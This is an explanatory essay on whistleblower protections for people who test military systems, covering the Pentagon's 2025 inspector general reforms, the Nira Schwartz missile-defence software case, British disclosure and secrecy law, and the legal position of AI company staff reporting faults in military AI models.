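On 30 September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told generals and admirals that he was changing an inspector general process that had been "weaponized". According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth Announces Series of War Department Reforms in Sweeping Speech*, he said it put "complainers, idealogues and poor performers in the driver's seat". His order to the armed services came out the same day, in a set of memos that opens with the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025).

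An inspector general's office must now judge whether a complaint is credible within seven duty days of receiving it, and then either close it or open an investigation. The office should treat a complaint as non-credible if it arrives more than a year after the event without "new compelling evidence", or if it repeats an earlier one without new facts. The services must keep records of people who repeatedly complain without credible evidence. The memo setting out these rules includes a reminder that false official statements are a crime, and a suggestion to use AI, with human oversight, to sort complaints.

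Some officials thought the complaint system needed changing. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, current and former officials agreed that people use complaints to settle scores, and those who spoke to Reuters knew of no previous deadline for evaluating complaints. An unfounded complaint can hold up a promotion or retirement for as long as it stays open. But Don Christensen, a former Air Force chief prosecutor, told the Associated Press that he knew of no data showing a crisis of serial complaints (*As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*, The Independent). Hegseth gave no evidence for his claim, and the Pentagon's inspector general was investigating him at the time for sharing details of military strikes on the Signal messaging app.

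The inspector general memo does not ban anonymous complaints, though the Associated Press reported that it ended them. Breaking Defense's *At gathering of top generals, Hegseth outlines his anti-woke vision* (2025) also says that Hegseth announced a push to ban them. A separate memo from the same day does replace anonymous reports with confidential ones, but in the military's equal opportunity programme, which handles discrimination and harassment.

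Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, two senior House Democrats, argued in House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* (2025) that seven days was too short for a fair assessment and conflicted with existing rules, which allow 60 days to review a reprisal complaint. They also objected to a requirement to tell the subject of a complaint every 14 days what the investigators would do next, because a guilty person could use the warning to destroy evidence or pressure witnesses.

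The Army's version deals with part of that last objection. STL.News' *Army IG Overhaul Restores Command Authority* (2026) describes a directive of 19 March 2026 under which lawyers check each update, which may not name witnesses or summarise the evidence. The subject still learns the next steps.

For an evaluator, the most important part of the Army directive may be how it handles a complaint that passes a first credibility assessment. The inspector general can refer the complaint to the command, but then has no authority over what the command does. The commander can reassess its credibility, except in some cases from the Pentagon's own hotline. A commander who is waiting for the drone has a reason to reject the complaint.

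The seven-day test also suits allegations of misconduct better than engineering warnings. Credible information must be more than speculation, and it must be either attributable to somebody or corroborated. Anyone can verify that there are no winter pictures, but an investigator with no training in machine learning has seven working days to decide whether a prediction that the classifier will fail in January is more than speculation. The rule on repeat complaints would have been a problem for Bob Peurifoy and his colleagues at Sandia, who gave much the same warning about nuclear weapons for sixteen years and had few new facts to add because the original ones were sufficient.

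The new system does help the evaluator in one way, because an Army complainant should now hear within about a week and a half whether a complaint will go forward, and then get an update every 14 duty days.

### How often do complainants win?

The public totals make it hard to tell how often reprisal complaints succeed. DoD OIG, the Pentagon inspector general's office, reported completing 16 administrative investigations between April and September 2025. That figure combines reprisals with misconduct by senior officials and attempts to stop service members from complaining, and it does not show how many cases the office upheld. It also leaves out complaints that the office closed without a full investigation. If an office received 400 complaints, investigated only the ten strongest and upheld five, it could report a success rate of 50% of the complaints it investigated, or about 1% of those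 it received.

More people may be complaining of retaliation. NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump* found that the Energy Department's inspector general opened 45 retaliation investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 5 the year before. Some of those cases could involve engineers at the department's weapons laboratories. However, the figures don't show how many complaints were upheld, and they don't cover the Pentagon.

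Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others across the government, and the Senate confirmed Platte Moring as the replacement that December, according to DoW OIG's *Official Biographies* (2026).

### Nira Schwartz and the decoys

The case that best shows the difference between the two kinds of help began in 1995, when the contractor TRW hired Nira Schwartz, a physicist and engineer. TRW was writing software for a "kill vehicle", a device meant to destroy a nuclear warhead by ramming it in space. An attacker would probably release decoys alongside the warhead, and from a distance each object would appear to the kill vehicle only as a flickering point of infrared light. The software had to identify which point was the warhead.

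Schwartz tested one of the main programs and concluded that it did not work. She said that TRW claimed a success rate above 95%, but that her tests showed between 5% and 15%. TRW dismissed her in February 1996, soon after she told her superiors they should inform the government. TRW denied her allegations.

She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a case on the government's behalf against a company that has cheated it. The act also requires the Justice Department to investigate the alleged fraud, so a contractor's employee can get an investigation that section 4701 does not provide, but only if the technical fault also involves a false claim for money. The Pentagon's criminal investigators took up her case, and one of them, Samuel Reed, came to believe her. He wrote that TRW's technology "does not, cannot, and will not work", as the *New York Times* reported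 in 2000.

The investigators were not missile engineers, so they needed technical advice. Nichols Research, a contractor that advised the programme, found weaknesses in the software but said it met nearly all its requirements. In 1998 the Pentagon's missile defence organisation asked a second group, the Phase One Engineering Team, to review the software. Its five scientists came from the Aerospace Corporation, the Livermore weapons laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Pentagon. They had data from a June 1997 flight test in which a sensor flew past a mock warhead and decoys. They reported that the software was basically sound, although it depended on knowing in advance roughly what the targets would look like. In 1999 the Justice Department declined to join Schwartz's suit.

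GAO examined the affair in two reports published in February 2002. It found that the sensor had not cooled as far as intended during the flight and had often detected targets where there were none. TRW and its partner Boeing had at first described the test very favourably, but by April 1998 they had disclosed the test's main limitations in writing. GAO also found that the Phase One scientists had used data that TRW had already processed instead of processing the raw flight data themselves, so their review could neither prove nor disprove TRW's claim that the software had picked out the warhead.

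The scientists were highly qualified and did not work for TRW, but they had no independent evidence, and the organisation buying the system had asked for their opinion. GAO did not rerun the software either. After six years and several reviews, nobody outside the company had published the one test that could have settled Schwartz's claim.

In May 2000 Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, wrote to the White House that the Phase One report's own data undermined its findings, because the warhead and the decoys flickered too much alike for any software to separate them reliably. The Pentagon responded by classifying his letter. He then accused the Lincoln Laboratory scientists of covering up a failure and asked MIT to investigate. A preliminary inquiry recommended a full one in 2002, but the Pentagon would not let MIT's investigators see the classified material. In 2006 MIT and the Pentagon agreed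 to a different review, led by an Air Force official and Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin. Postol objected that Lockheed Martin had worked on missile defence. Nobody found the scientists guilty of misconduct, and Postol's criticism of the physics does not depend on whether they acted honestly.

Secrecy also ended the lawsuit. The court dismissed it after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would harm national security. The secrets were real, since a country that knew how the software chose its target could design a better decoy. But the court never ruled on Schwartz's firing or the software. The Pentagon had already chosen a rival kill vehicle made by Raytheon in late 1998, so officials had less reason to find out whether she had been right about TRW's software.

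### Britain: protection with large gaps

Britain's whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, in one way protects evaluators more broadly than the American statutes. It covers a worker who reasonably believes that information tends to show a danger to any individual's health or safety, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The danger need not be "substantial and specific", so a tester worried about the safety of one lorry driver could qualify. The act applies to civil servants and company employees, including the QinetiQ staff who now do much of the testing at Boscombe Down. A worker who suffers for making a protected disclosure can take a claim to an employment tribunal. The deadline has long been three months. Parliament voted in 2025 to extend it to six, and the change is due no earlier than October 2026.

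The act does not cover members of the armed forces or staff of the intelligence agencies. An RAF officer who reports a fault in the classifier can use the ministry's internal procedures and the service complaints system, but cannot take a whistleblowing claim to a tribunal. If an RAF officer and a civil servant both lost their next promotion for signing the same letter about missing winter pictures, only the civil servant could bring a claim.

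British law has no equivalent of the American referral that obliges a department to investigate. Workers can take a concern to a regulator on an official list, such as the Health and Safety Executive, and the law protects them when they do. The regulator must publish a yearly summary of the disclosures it receives, but whistleblowing law does not require it to examine any particular one.

A worker also loses protection if making the disclosure is itself a crime, as it often is with information about weapons. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a Crown servant or government contractor commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure of defence information without authority. "Defence" includes the development and operation of equipment, and damage can include making the armed forces less capable. A report that a targeting model cannot detect vehicles under snow, for example, would help an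 enemy camouflage its vehicles. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The House of Lords confirmed in 2002, in the case of the former intelligence officer David Shayler, that the act has no public interest defence. An MP is not automatically an authorised recipient, so an evaluator should ask for an authorised route before sending anything classified to Parliament.

In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner with the power to receive and investigate such concerns. The commissioner would have been closer to the American system than anything Britain has now. Parliament passed the National Security Act in 2023 without adopting either idea.

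The government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, often called the Hillsborough Law, in September 2025. It would impose a duty of candour on public bodies and officials, requiring them to be frank with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, and would make it an offence to seriously mislead the public. The bill stalled in the Commons in January 2026, when bereaved families objected to its treatment of the intelligence services. The text may well have changed since then, because Andy Burnham campaigned for such a law for years before becoming prime minister.

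The bill might have helped the families of the Chinook and Nimrod crews, because it would apply once an investigation begins. An evaluator in September has no inquest to give evidence to, and a duty to be candid with investigators does not require anyone to start an investigation.

### Staff at AI companies

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026, about a week after the company agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She called this a governance concern and said the company had rushed the announcement before defining the safeguards. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

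She objected to how the company made a decision and did not report a fault in a model. Whistleblower law offers little help in such a case. Nobody had dismissed her, a disagreement about company policy would probably not count as a disclosure, and section 4701 does not list the public as a recipient. A resignation draws attention, but the company also loses someone who could have kept asking questions.

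California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest AI models, so a head of hardware might not qualify. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a danger monthly updates on the investigation, and brief their directors every quarter. These requirements go beyond protection from reprisal towards a duty to respond, which few whistleblower laws contain.

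However, SB 53 barely covers military work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A tester who learned that the Army's model was reporting enemy vehicles that didn't exist would struggle to show that the law applied, and a single bad strike would probably fall below the threshold of 50 casualties. The law also doesn't authorize anyone to pass classified information to the state's attorney general.

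The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and in July 2026 campaigners were still asking Congress to pass it. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger was not catastrophic. It would not declassify anything, so a tester on a secret project would still have to find a recipient with the right clearance.

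Until Congress acts, the older contractor law, Section 4701, may be the best protection for AI company staff who work on military systems. An OpenAI or Google engineer on a Pentagon contract is a contractor's employee like any other, and can take classified evidence to cleared staff in the inspector general's office. But the Pentagon often buys AI through "other transactions", flexible agreements that are neither ordinary procurement contracts nor grants, such as its $200 million prototype deal with OpenAI in June 2025. Section 4701 refers to contracts and grants, so a company's lawyers might argue that it does not apply to these agreements. The Pentagon has published so little about its 2026 agreements that an engineer may need to ask a lawyer which kind covers their work before reporting anything.

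Even a perfect version of these laws would not require anyone to check the Army's vehicle counts. Under the federal bill, the Labor Department would investigate why the company had dismissed the engineer, but it would have no duty to run the model on a morning when no drone had flown.
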